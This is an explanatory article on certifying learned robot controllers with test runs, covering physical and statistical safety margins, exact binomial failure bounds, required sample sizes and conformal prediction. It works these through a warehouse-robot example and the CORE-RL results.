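# Safety margins and finite-sample guarantees for learned controllers

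## What does it mean to certify a learned controller with a margin?

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that steers a machine or a simulated system by a rule it acquired in training. This rule, which robotics papers also call a policy, turns observations (camera images, laser distances, joint angles) into actions. Engineers write a traditional controller by hand, using equations that describe the machine. For a learned controller, they supply example behaviour or a reward, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until its actions score well.

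Certifying a learned controller means making a checkable statement about its safety before it is deployed. No one can test it in every situation it will meet, so the statement relies on a finite number of tests and a safety margin, which is extra room beyond what the safety limit requires.

Suppose a warehouse robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people. This rule is invented, though TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) gives 500 mm as a clearance between driverless trucks and fixed structures. A test run, or rollout, is one complete episode of the robot at work from a sampled starting situation (where the people stand, how the pallets lie, and what load the robot carries). Each run gets a safety score, which is positive if the robot kept the limit and negative if it broke it. Here the score is the robot's smallest distance from any person during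 the run, minus 0.5 m. If that distance is 0.62 m, the run scores +0.12 m. If it is 0.45 m, the run scores −0.05 m and counts as a failure, even if the robot broke the limit only once.

Formal-methods researchers use a similar measure. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on quantities that vary over time. The logic's "robustness" function measures by how much a recorded signal satisfies or violates a requirement.

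The definition of failure can decide whether a controller passes. A robot that never leaves its charging dock keeps a safe distance from everything but does no work. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing controllers that a vendor delivers sealed, therefore counts a run as failed if the controller either breaks the safety budget or does not finish the task. One of its simulated cars was unsafe in 3.0% of runs but failed under the combined definition in 4.6%. The limit was 5%, so the combined definition cut the gap from 2.0 percentage points to 0.4. For the warehouse robot, a run fails only if its safety score is negative.

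### Why not read the network, or test everything?

The ideal certificate would be a proof. A verification program takes a set of possible inputs, say every laser reading consistent with a person 0.6 m ahead, and a set of forbidden outputs, say any command to drive forward, and searches for an input that produces a forbidden output. If none exists, the controller is safe for that set of inputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that this search is NP-hard and that its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. In one comparison it reports, on a small collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the unsafe inputs, while a method that relies partly on sampling covered 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds.

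Even a completed proof of this kind covers only one decision at a time. A controller's decisions affect the situations it faces later, and small errors can add up over a long run until the robot is somewhere it should not be. Proofs about whole runs require a model of the warehouse and the people in it, and Marzari and colleagues find that methods for producing such proofs scale poorly.

Current robots are even harder to verify. Most verification tools expect fairly small networks of a simple layered type, as Manganaris and colleagues point out, but the strongest robot policies use transformers and diffusion models. Tools have made good progress on controllers that receive a few numbers, such as position and velocity, but to handle controllers that work from images, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) had to include a learned stand-in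 for the camera in the proof. A vendor may also refuse to share the network.

Exhaustive testing is infeasible because there are too many possible cases. A scanner that returns 100 distances, each rounded to ten levels, has 10^100 possible readings, and a run is a long sequence of readings. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) observes that computing an exact failure rate would require going through every possible trajectory.

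The remaining option is sampling, which means running the controller many times and counting the failures. Sampling does not require examining the inside of the network, and the computation it needs does not grow explosively with complexity. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the number of samples they need depends on the confidence the user wants and not on the dimension of the state or action space. However, sampling alone can never show that the failure rate is exactly zero.

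### Two kinds of margin

Suppose the warehouse engineers set the robot's planner to keep 0.7 m from people when the rule requires only 0.5 m. The extra 0.2 m is a physical margin that allows for errors during a run, such as a sensor that overestimates a distance, a dusty floor that lengthens braking, or a person who steps sideways.

Industrial safety standards build up such distances term by term. The protective separation between a person and a robot arm is

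S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops, S_r is the distance the robot covers while reacting, and S_s is its stopping distance. C allows for a hand that intrudes before the sensor registers it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the separation-distance formulas are now in a binding annex of the 2025 industrial robot standard, ISO 10218.

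*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a person moving at 0.8 m/s, a robot moving at 0.3 m/s, a reaction time of 0.08 s and a stopping time of 0.15 s, which gives an S_h of 0.184 m and an S_r of 0.024 m. C is 0.08 m and the two measurement terms are 0.02 m each, so the total is about 0.33 m, excluding the robot's stopping distance. Only 0.04 m of this allows for measurement error, and a person moving twice as fast as assumed would cover another 0.184 m. A physical margin protects against errors up to a planned size but doesn't indicate how often larger ones occur.

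A statistical margin has different units. It is the gap between the failure rate observed in testing and the highest rate testers will tolerate, and it allows for chance variation in the test runs. Suppose the warehouse operator tolerates failure in 1% of runs and wants 95% confidence. An exact binomial calculation then allows at most four failures in 1,000 test runs, an observed rate of 0.4%, which leaves a statistical margin of 0.6 percentage points. The simulated car above failed in 4.6% of 10,000 runs, but GS and colleagues rejected it at their 5% limit because the upper bound on its true failure rate was 5.1%.

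Widening the planned clearance between the robot and people may make failures rarer, but it doesn't provide a figure for how rare they are. Requiring a lower observed failure rate makes that figure more trustworthy without increasing the clearance. Engineers who want both a safer robot and a figure for its failure rate will usually need both margins.

Engineers relied on physical margins long before anyone trained a controller. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) notes that structural engineers calculate loads to a precision of 0.01% and then add a margin of 50–100%. Galambos, a structural engineer, traced these factors to past successes and failures and to research on how structures behave. He wrote that they seem to imply absolute safety but are the profession's judgment of what is safe most of the time. Probabilistic risk assessment has since replaced them in many places. *Should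 probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) argues for keeping both, because some dangers can't be given a meaningful probability. The same argument applies to robots, because test runs can estimate the risk in situations somebody thought to sample, but in others spare distance may be the only protection.

### The form of a certificate

Certificates based on test runs come in many versions, but nearly all fit one sentence: with confidence 1−δ over the test data, a new run fails with probability at most ε, provided that the new run comes from the tested distribution. If p is the controller's true and unknown failure probability, the first two clauses amount to

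Pr(p ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability is over the draw of the test runs.

The failure probability ε applies to a single new run, so a robot that just meets ε = 1% has about a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 independent runs. The 1% is also an average over situations. A robot can meet it and still fail every time at one blind corner, if that corner comes up in 1% of runs and the robot never fails elsewhere.

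The phrase "with confidence 1−δ over the test data" describes the testing procedure. A controller's true failure rate is fixed, but the test sample varies, so a bad controller may pass by luck. The chance of that is at most δ. If a company tested 100 different robots that all truly failed more than 1% of the time, a procedure with δ = 5% would pass at most five of them on average. Schnitzer and colleagues connect this to the older phrase "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence 1−δ and "approximately" to the remaining risk ε.

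So ε and δ are different risks, and trading one for the other has practical consequences. The people on the warehouse floor face ε on every run. At 200 runs a day, ε = 1% permits two failures a day on average. The operator takes the risk δ once, when signing off the robot. If the robot passed the test when it should have failed, its real failure rate will be above ε for as long as it works. A smaller δ makes the test harder to pass by luck but does not make the robot any safer.

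GS and colleagues allowed a 10% chance of error overall, but they tested each controller under nine noise settings and wanted all nine bounds to hold simultaneously, so they gave each setting a ninth of the 10%. That produced the refused car's bound of 5.1%. If they had allowed the full 10% for that one setting, the same 460 failures would have given a bound of about 4.9%, and the car would have passed.

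Papers disagree about symbols, so it helps to fix four of them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Warehouse robot | Other notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | tolerated failure probability per run | 1% | α, p* |
| δ | largest chance that the certificate is wrong through bad luck in the test data | 5% | β |
| n | number of independent test runs | 1,000 | N |
| k | number of failures among them | at most 4 | |

The symbol δ can also denote a distance. In *Certify, Then Select* (2026), which concerns steering robots around moving hazards, δ is the furthest the robot may stray from its predicted position.

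### What independent sampling requires

The arithmetic behind ε and δ is valid only if the n runs are independent draws from one distribution, which fixes how often each starting situation and disturbance occurs. Independence means that knowing how one run ended doesn't help predict how the next will end. These conditions are easy to arrange in simulation. GS and colleagues froze each controller before testing, drew a new starting state and new noise for every episode, and reset the simulator so that nothing carried over.

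Collecting independent trials on a real warehouse floor takes discipline. A hundred runs on one afternoon, with the same two workers and the same pallets, are closer to one observation of the warehouse than to a hundred. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) also points out that an episode of 1,000 steps is still one trial, because each step depends on the one before.

The right sample count also depends on the claim. If the robot makes 100 runs in each of ten warehouses, a claim about those ten warehouses rests on 1,000 runs, but a claim about a new warehouse rests on a sample of only ten. In their worked example, Schnitzer and colleagues sample 250 tasks and make 1,000 runs on each. Their bound accounts separately for the limited number of tasks and the limited number of runs per task.

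### How a certificate can mislead

A certificate can falsely reassure people if it is based on too few tests, or if the environment or the controller has changed since those tests.

Gao and colleagues calculate that, at 95% confidence, 20 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 13.9%, and 50 such runs with a rate as high as 5.8%. A common textbook formula misses this because it estimates uncertainty from the observed failure rate, so it gives zero uncertainty when there are no failures. A finite-sample guarantee avoids this error because it holds for the actual number of tests, without an approximation that becomes accurate only with many tests.

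Running more tests in one environment does not show how a controller will perform in a changed one. GS and colleagues measured a failure rate of 2.9% for one simulated robot over 10,000 runs, which is ample data. When they added random noise to both its observations and its actions, the rate rose to 68%. With the same level of noise on the actions alone, the rate was 3.0%, so the size of a change is a poor guide to how much it increases failures. Cameras are a known weak point. In one benchmark that Gao and colleagues cite, altered camera views cut a robot-arm controller's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%.

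People can also be part of the changed environment. The guarantee in *Certify, Then Select* assumes that the hazard does not react to the robot, and this assumption fails when the hazard is a warehouse worker.

Changes to a controller can be easy to overlook when they don't involve retraining. Gao and colleagues report a case in which engineers stored the weights of OpenVLA, a robot controller that follows instructions in everyday language, at 8-bit precision to save memory. Success fell from 71.3% to 58.1%, which the developers attributed to slower computation that altered the timing of the robot's reactions. With 80 runs per version, the gap is a little under two standard errors, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the compressed controller needs its own tests. A change of margin also requires new tests. If an engineer is unhappy with the results at 0.5 m and raises the planned clearance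 to 0.7 m, the robot will take different routes and meet people in different places, so the earlier runs tested a different controller.

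## How many test runs does a safety claim need?

Engineers have to retest a controller each time they change it or its margin, so the number of runs each test needs matters. That number depends on the tolerated failure probability ε, the accepted chance δ of passing a bad controller by luck, and most of all how far the controller's true failure rate is below ε.

### When no run fails

The simplest test passes the warehouse robot only if it completes n independent runs without a failure. A robot that truly fails with probability p per run manages this with probability (1−p)^n. If p is above ε, that probability is smaller than (1−ε)^n. The tester therefore keeps the chance of passing such a robot within δ by choosing n so that

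(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 5% and δ = 5% the ratio of logarithms is 58.4, so the test takes 59 runs.

| Tolerated failure rate ε | Clean runs at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about half as many runs again, while a tenfold cut in ε takes about ten times as many. For small ε, the formula is close to n = ln(1/δ)/ε. Since ln 20 is about 3, n is roughly 3/ε at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the "rule of three". Showing that the failure rate is below 0.01% at that confidence takes 29,956 runs without a failure, which is why very rare failures are hard to rule out by testing alone.

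The rule also rejects many robots that meet the 5% limit. A robot that truly fails in 1% of runs completes 59 runs without a failure only 55% of the time. At a true failure rate of 3%, the chance is 17%. A vendor can't fix this by starting a new set of 59 runs after each failure and leaving the failures out of the results, because a robot that fails in 5% of runs would also pass eventually.

### Counting the failures exactly

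Clopper and Pearson published the standard way of counting them in 1934. After k failures in n runs, their upper bound is the failure probability p at which k or fewer failures would turn up with probability exactly δ:

Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j) = δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n runs fail. The tester passes the controller if the bound is at most ε. With k = 0 the sum has a single term, and the equation becomes the zero-failure rule.

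By construction, the bound can fall below the true failure rate only if the test produced so few failures that the probability of getting that many or fewer was below δ. Such results occur with probability at most δ, so the guarantee holds for any true failure rate and any n, however small.

At a 5% limit and 95% confidence, a tester needs 93 runs to allow one failure, and 124, 153 or 181 to allow two, three or four. At a 1% limit, allowing zero, one, two, three or four failures takes 299, 473, 628, 773 or 913 runs. A tester who plans 92 runs at the 5% limit can't allow any failures, so a robot with a true failure rate of 1% passes only 40% of the time. Adding one more run allows one failure and raises the robot's chance of passing to 76%.

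Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, which treats the observed failure rate p̂ as if it followed a bell curve:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The formula gives zero uncertainty when no run fails, and adding runs does not reliably make its intervals more accurate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that when the true rate is 0.5%, the formula's 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 runs but only 79.2% of the time with 592.

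This happens because failures come in whole numbers. With exactly one failure, the upper end of the interval is just above 0.5% after 591 runs but just below it after 592, so the interval then misses the true rate of 0.5%. About 15% of 592-run tests end with exactly one failure, and the intervals they produce all make the robot look safer than it is. When failures are this rare, the bell curve poorly approximates their number, which has a lopsided distribution over 0, 1, 2 and a few more.

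The formula's average error understates the problem for certified controllers, whose success rates are supposed to be near 1, where the formula is worst. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. They found that with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time on average.

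Brown and colleagues call Clopper and Pearson's bound "wastefully conservative" because its real error rate is often far below δ. They prefer alternatives such as the Wilson interval, as do Bowyer and colleagues. This objection matters less for a safety certificate, because the Wilson interval's error rate can exceed δ. A one-sided Wilson bound would certify a failure rate of at most 5% after 52 runs without a failure, but a robot that fails in 5% of runs would pass this test 6.9% of the time, more than the stated 5% error rate. Brown and colleagues make an exception for users who insist that the error never exceed its stated level.

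### The price of a narrow gap

A good controller should also have a good chance of passing. Suppose the limit is 5%, the tester accepts a 5% chance of passing a robot that sits exactly at the limit, and the vendor wants a 90% chance that the robot on offer passes. If its true failure rate is p, the number of runs is about

n ≈ [(1.645 √(ε(1 − ε)) + 1.282 √(p(1 − p))) / (ε − p)]².

This formula uses a bell-curve approximation, as does NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US standards agency on testing the proportion of defective products. The approximation does little harm in planning because the tester still applies the exact bound to the results. At a true rate of 1%, the formula gives 148 runs and an exact calculation gives 153.

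| True failure rate | Gap to the 5% limit | Runs needed | Highest observed rate that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 points | about 150 | 2.0% |
| 3% | 2 points | about 830 | 3.7% |
| 4.5% | 0.5 points | about 15,600 | 4.7% |

The number of runs needed grows roughly as one over the square of the gap. The observed failure rate varies around the true rate, and this variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the gap requires about four times as many runs. The increases in the table are slightly steeper because the observed rate also varies more when the true rate is 3% or 4.5% than when it is 1%.

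A controller's statistical margin is the gap between its true failure rate and the limit. Halving a robot's failure rate from 3% to 1.5% before testing saves hundreds of runs, and improving a robot at 4.5% may cost less than certifying it as it is. A robot whose true rate is at the limit won't reliably pass, however many runs it gets.

GS and colleagues list the fewest runs that can certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence, given the number of failures. With ten failures, a tester needs 306 runs, an observed rate of 3.3%, and with a hundred failures, 2,275 runs, a rate of 4.4%. They suggest adding runs only while a pass still looks possible. This saves runs, but the exact bound assumes that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance, and someone who checks after every run and stops at the first pass has many chances to pass by luck. Testers who check repeatedly need a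 sequential test, such as the one that *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops for comparing robot policies.

### Twelve sealed controllers

CORE-RL, a test for sealed controllers that GS and colleagues published in October 2026, uses these bounds. Their motivating example is a telecoms operator that buys software from several vendors to control antenna tilt and transmission power.

They tried it on three simulated machines: a four-legged "ant", a car, and a simple "point" robot that must reach a goal. Four training algorithms each produced one controller per machine. Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, maximise reward alone. The other two are "Lagrangian" versions of these, which add a penalty for unsafe behaviour and adjust its weight during training. Because each combination was trained only once, the results describe twelve particular networks and are weak evidence about the algorithms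 in general.

GS and colleagues then ran each controller 10,000 times in every test setting. They used their combined definition of failure, with a safety budget of 100 for each run's safety cost, which is a running total of unsafe moments. To pass, a controller needed an upper bound of at most 5% on its probability of failure. Without added noise, two of the twelve controllers passed.

| Machine and algorithm | Task failures | Safety failures | Combined | Upper bound | Verdict |
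|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | rejected |
| Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | passed |
| Car, PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | rejected |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | rejected |
| Point, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | passed |

The TRPO ant broke its safety budget in nearly every run, yet a buyer who checked only task performance would have accepted it. Checking only safety would have led the buyer to accept the PPO-Lagrangian car, which failed one task in ten.

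The choice of a budget of 100 had a large effect. The Lagrangian controllers were trained with a cost limit of 25. GS and colleagues recalculated the TRPO-Lagrangian car's bounds for other budgets, averaged over nine settings with small bounded disturbances. The average bound was 5.2% at a budget of 100, 22% at 50 and 46% at 25, so the result would not have been close if a buyer had held the car to its training limit.

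### Nine settings and one close call

The rejected TRPO-Lagrangian car is an example of making several safety claims at once. GS and colleagues wanted to map the noise levels at which a controller is safe, a region that engineers call its operational design domain. They tested three levels of observation noise with three levels of action noise, which gave nine settings and nine bounds. If each bound has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be far above 10%.

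The study's remedy is to split the 10% equally among the nine bounds, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction. Each bound then has a 1.1% chance of error, and the chance that at least one is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the nine, 10%, even if the errors are related.

Whether the car passes depends on the correction. Its 460 failures give an upper bound of 5.10% with the correction and 4.88% without it. Both bounds are valid, but for different claims. An operator who decided beforehand to certify only the noise-free setting doesn't need the correction, but one who wants to certify the whole map does, and can't drop it after seeing which settings came close.

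Chance could also have changed the verdict. Under the corrected bound, another setting passed with 449 failures and a third failed with 451, while chance alone shifts such a count by about 21 in either direction. The car even passed when GS and colleagues added noise to its actions, with 444 failures at the lower noise level and 435 at the higher one. Those drops are too small to suggest that noise made the car safer.

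Two other experiments in the study each included another 10,000 noise-free runs of the same car, which failed 459 and 481 times. Together, the three batches have 1,400 failures in 30,000 runs, an observed rate of 4.67%. The corrected bound on the pooled data is 4.95%, so the car passes the 5% limit. Its true failure rate is probably a few tenths of a percentage point below the limit, and 10,000 runs were too few to establish that, much as the planning formula predicts for a gap this narrow.

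The correction covers the nine settings of one controller under one type of noise. GS and colleagues did not extend it across the twelve controllers or the types of disturbance, so the chance of at least one error across all their results could exceed 10%.

### What noise did to the failure rates

The same grid shows where the failures come from. The table gives combined failure rates for the three TRPO-Lagrangian controllers under Gaussian noise at the study's highest level, which is 0.10 on a scale tied to each signal's range.

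| Machine | No noise | Action noise only | Sensor noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.8% | 36.0% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Car | 4.6% | 4.4% | 83.4% | 84.2% |
| Point | 2.9% | 3.0% | 67.4% | 68.2% |

Sensor noise causes nearly all of the added failures. Once the observations are noisy, adding noise to the actions raises the failure rate by less than one percentage point. Most of the new failures are unfinished tasks. With both kinds of noise, the point robot missed its goal in 63% of runs and broke its safety budget in 15%, up from 2% without noise. The ant never broke its budget under the same conditions.

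Other changes had smaller effects on the TRPO-Lagrangian car. A "mild" change to the layout of its surroundings raised its failure rate to 18.9%, and a "hard" one raised it to 15.8%, so the labels do not match the actual difficulty. GS and colleagues describe the car as unreliable when its actions are delayed, but in their detailed results it passed in seven of twelve delay settings, including all three with the longest delay. It also earned less reward with that delay, so it may have been safer because it got less done.

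### Bounding an average instead of a count

Buyers often want a guarantee about an average too, such as the mean reward per run, and Clopper and Pearson's bound works only for counts. Hoeffding's inequality covers any quantity that always stays between two known limits a and b. For the average μ̂ of n independent runs and the true mean μ,

Pr(μ ≤ μ̂ − t) ≤ exp(−2nt² / (b − a)²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the amount to subtract from the observed average:

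t = (b − a) √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

This formula uses the width of the allowed range, not the actual spread of the results, because the inequality has to hold even if rare runs land at the far end of that range.

In CORE-RL, n = 10,000 and δ = 1.1% make the square root 0.015. The TRPO-Lagrangian point robot earned an average reward of 21.72, and GS and colleagues report a lower bound of −278.27. They subtracted 300 from the average, which implies that they allowed a run's reward to vary over a range of 20,000. The bound is true but vacuous, meaning too loose to be useful to the buyer. With both kinds of noise, the same robot's average reward fell to 0.95 and its bound was −299.04, close to the bound for the working robot. Lifting the noise-free bound above zero would take about 1.9 million runs.

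Subtracting the same 300 matters little for the ant, whose average of 2,863 becomes a lower bound of 2,563. The allowed range for safety cost was 1,000, so the point robot's average cost of 29.3 has an upper bound of 44.3. This bound is useful because it is below the budget of 100. A tester who can justify a narrow range before the test gets a useful bound from the same runs.

Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for failure counts. With no failures, it needs 600 runs to certify a 5% limit at 95% confidence, while the exact rule needs 59. For the car, Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper bound of 6.1%. Tighter methods for averages include Bernstein's inequality and newer bounds derived from betting, both named in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), which adds simulator results to a limited number of real runs. Bernstein's inequality accounts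 for how much the results vary, so it helps when most runs score about the same.

### Per step, per run or per day

A failure probability means little unless we know whether it is per step or per run. Schnitzer and colleagues give a small example in which a simulated agent must take five steps and slips at each one with probability p. It succeeds with probability (1−p)^5, so a 1% risk per step is a 4.9% risk per run.

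Their own certificate is based on the number of tasks sampled, and for the robot each task could be a warehouse. By the zero-failure rule, a claim that at least 95% of new warehouses will meet a performance requirement requires 59 sampled warehouses that all meet it. In practice it requires more, because each warehouse's failure rate is an estimate.

The people on the floor care about longer periods than one run. If runs are independent, a risk of ε per run becomes

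1 − (1 − ε)^m

over m runs, which gives the 63% mentioned earlier for ε = 1% and m = 100. To bring the risk over 100 runs down to 1%, the robot needs a per-run risk of about 0.01%. Certifying that at 95% confidence takes 29,808 clean runs, a hundred times the 299 that certify 1% per run.

The conversion from per-run to daily risk is wrong if the runs share a cause of failure. Suppose the robot makes 100 runs a day, its scanner is dirty on one day in a hundred, and it fails on every run that day and on no other day. Its per-run risk is still 1%, but its risk of any failure on a given day is also 1%, far below the converted figure of 63%. If it instead fails once every day, perhaps when the afternoon sun reaches one aisle, the per-run risk is still 1% but the daily risk is 100%. An operator who wants to make a claim about daily risk should therefore sample days, and 299 sampled days without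 a failure would support a 1% limit.

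## How is the size of a margin calculated from test data?

To calculate how much clearance the warehouse robot needs, engineers record the size of the error in each run, because counting failures can show only whether the robot passes at a given clearance. Conformal prediction ranks these errors and sets the margin equal to one of them, selected so that the error in the next run exceeds the margin with at most a chosen probability.

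### From ranked errors to a clearance

Suppose the robot has a neural network that predicts where people will walk, and a planner that steers around the predicted positions. The rule requires 0.5 m from the actual people, so the planner needs extra room for wrong predictions. In "split" conformal prediction, engineers calculate that room as follows:

1. Train the prediction network, then leave it unchanged.
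2. Make n new runs, independent of the training data. For each run, record the largest distance, at any moment, between a person's predicted and actual positions.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error at rank r = ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and add it to the 0.5 m.

With 100 runs and ε = 10%, the formula gives 0.9 × 101 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91, so the margin is the 91st smallest error. If that error is 0.19 m, the planner keeps 0.5 + 0.19 = 0.69 m from the predicted positions. As long as the predictions in a new run are off by no more than 0.19 m, the actual distance is at least 0.5 m.

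The "split" is between the training data and the n calibration runs. A network usually predicts its training data better than new data, so a margin based on its training errors would be too small.

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner of this kind for simulated robots and cars among pedestrians. Its guarantee assumes that the planner can always find a route that respects the margin, and that the robot's movements don't change how people walk. Under those conditions, ε is an upper limit on the failure rate. The actual rate is often lower, because a person who isn't where the robot expected may be further away, or the route may have left more space than the margin required.

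### Why ranking the errors works

The proof requires only that the errors be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Errors from independent runs drawn from the same distribution are exchangeable.

When the new run's error is ranked together with the n old ones, exchangeability makes it equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. It is no larger than the r-th smallest old error exactly when it is among the r smallest of all n + 1, which has probability r/(n + 1). Since r is (1 − ε)(n + 1) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − ε. For 100 runs it is 91/101, or 90.1%. Ties can only raise the probability.

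The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or on how the errors are distributed. A poor network still gets a valid margin, but a large one. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey of the method's uses in control, note that if no two errors are equal, the probability that the margin covers a new error is at most 1 − ε + 1/(n + 1), which exceeds the required 1 − ε by only 1/(n + 1).

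The rank can't be higher than n, so the method needs at least (1 − ε)/ε runs, which is 9 runs for ε = 10% and 99 for ε = 1%. With fewer runs, the formula gives a rank above n, which corresponds to no recorded error, so the margin has to be infinite for the guarantee to hold.

Exchangeability fails if the new run comes from different conditions. Adding the margin can itself change those conditions, because the margin determines how the controller moves, which determines the errors (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*).

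### An average over calibration sets

Ninety-nine runs are enough for a 1% limit here, while showing a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence took 299 runs without a failure. The limit here, like the 90.1% above, applies to an average over both the calibration runs and the new run. An operator has only one set of calibration runs, and if that set happens to contain few large errors, the margin will be too small for as long as the robot uses it.

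The 2024 survey by Lindemann and colleagues gives the size of this effect. If the errors vary continuously, the share of new runs that stay within the margin follows a beta distribution across calibration sets, with parameters r and n + 1 − r. For 100 runs and ε = 10%, this distribution has a mean of 90.1% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. More than 10% of new runs therefore exceed the margin for about 45% of calibration sets, and more than 15% exceed it for about one set in twenty. With 1,000 runs, the standard deviation falls to just under one percentage point.

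The survey also illustrates the average with a simulated robot that has to reach two places located by noisy sensors. Each of 500 trials used a new calibration set and one new test case. The share of test cases within the margin was 96.3% with 100 calibration samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000, against a target of 95%. Even the smallest sets come close to the target because averaging over 500 calibration sets hides the differences between them.

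An operator of a single robot will usually want a guarantee that, with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration runs, at most a fraction ε of new runs will exceed the margin in use. This guarantee has the same form as the certificates based on counting failures, and conformal prediction can provide it if engineers choose a higher rank.

### How much higher the rank must be

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved two ways to choose it. The simpler one uses Hoeffding's inequality and raises the target share from 1 − ε to

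1 − ε + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For ε = 10%, δ = 5% and 100 runs, the correction is 12.2 percentage points. The target becomes 102.2%, which no ranked error can meet, so 100 runs certify no finite margin. With 1,000 runs the correction is 3.9 points, and the margin is the 939th smallest error. (The survey's version of the formula also counts the new run and gives the 940th.)

Vovk's more precise version uses the binomial distribution directly. Let q be the ideal margin, which new runs exceed with probability exactly ε. If the r-th smallest error is below q, then at most n − r of the calibration runs had errors above q. The engineers therefore choose the smallest r for which that is unlikely enough:

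Σ C(n, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(n−j) ≤ δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, n − r.

This is the same sum as in Clopper and Pearson's bound, with "error above the margin" in place of "failure". For ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the margin is the 96th smallest of 100 errors or the 916th smallest of 1,000. With ε = 1% instead, the margin from 1,000 runs is the 996th smallest error. Four errors are then above the margin, which matches the four failures allowed by the counting test.

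Suppose the robot's worst error per run averages 8 cm and follows an exponential distribution, in which larger errors are steadily rarer. The table gives each rank and the average size of the resulting margin in metres. If the engineers knew the distribution, they would need margins of 0.18 m for ε = 10% and 0.37 m for ε = 1%.

| ε | Runs | Average guarantee | Exact, 95% confidence | Hoeffding, 95% confidence |
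|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 91st, 0.19 m | 96th, 0.25 m | none |
| 10% | 1,000 | 901st, 0.18 m | 916th, 0.20 m | 939th, 0.22 m |
| 1% | 299 | 297th, 0.38 m | 299th, 0.50 m | none |
| 1% | 1,000 | 991st, 0.37 m | 996th, 0.43 m | none |
| 1% | 14,979 | 14,831st, 0.37 m | 14,850th, 0.38 m | 14,979th, 0.82 m |

At ε = 1%, Hoeffding's correction gives no finite margin with fewer than 14,979 runs, and at 14,979 the margin equals the largest error observed. The exact version gives a finite margin from 299 runs. With the same 14,979 runs and the same guarantee, Hoeffding's margin is 0.82 m and the exact margin is 0.38 m. More than half of the larger margin therefore comes from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality. An engineer whose margin looks unworkable should check how it was calculated before slowing the robot down or paying for more tests.

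Vovk calls the Hoeffding version "simple but somewhat crude". Its correction is the same for every ε, because the inequality has to allow for a count that varies as much as the number of heads in fair coin tosses. When only 1% of runs exceed the margin, the count varies about a fifth as much. The 2024 survey by Lindemann and colleagues gives a refined correction for small ε,

√(2ε ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n,

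which produces a finite margin at ε = 1% with fewer than 2,000 runs. That is still several times what the exact version needs, and a computer can evaluate the exact sum almost instantly.

### Fixing the rank in advance

All these guarantees require the engineers to choose ε before they see the errors. If they notice that the 88th error is much smaller than the 91st and decide that a 13% risk is acceptable after all, the guarantee doesn't cover that choice.

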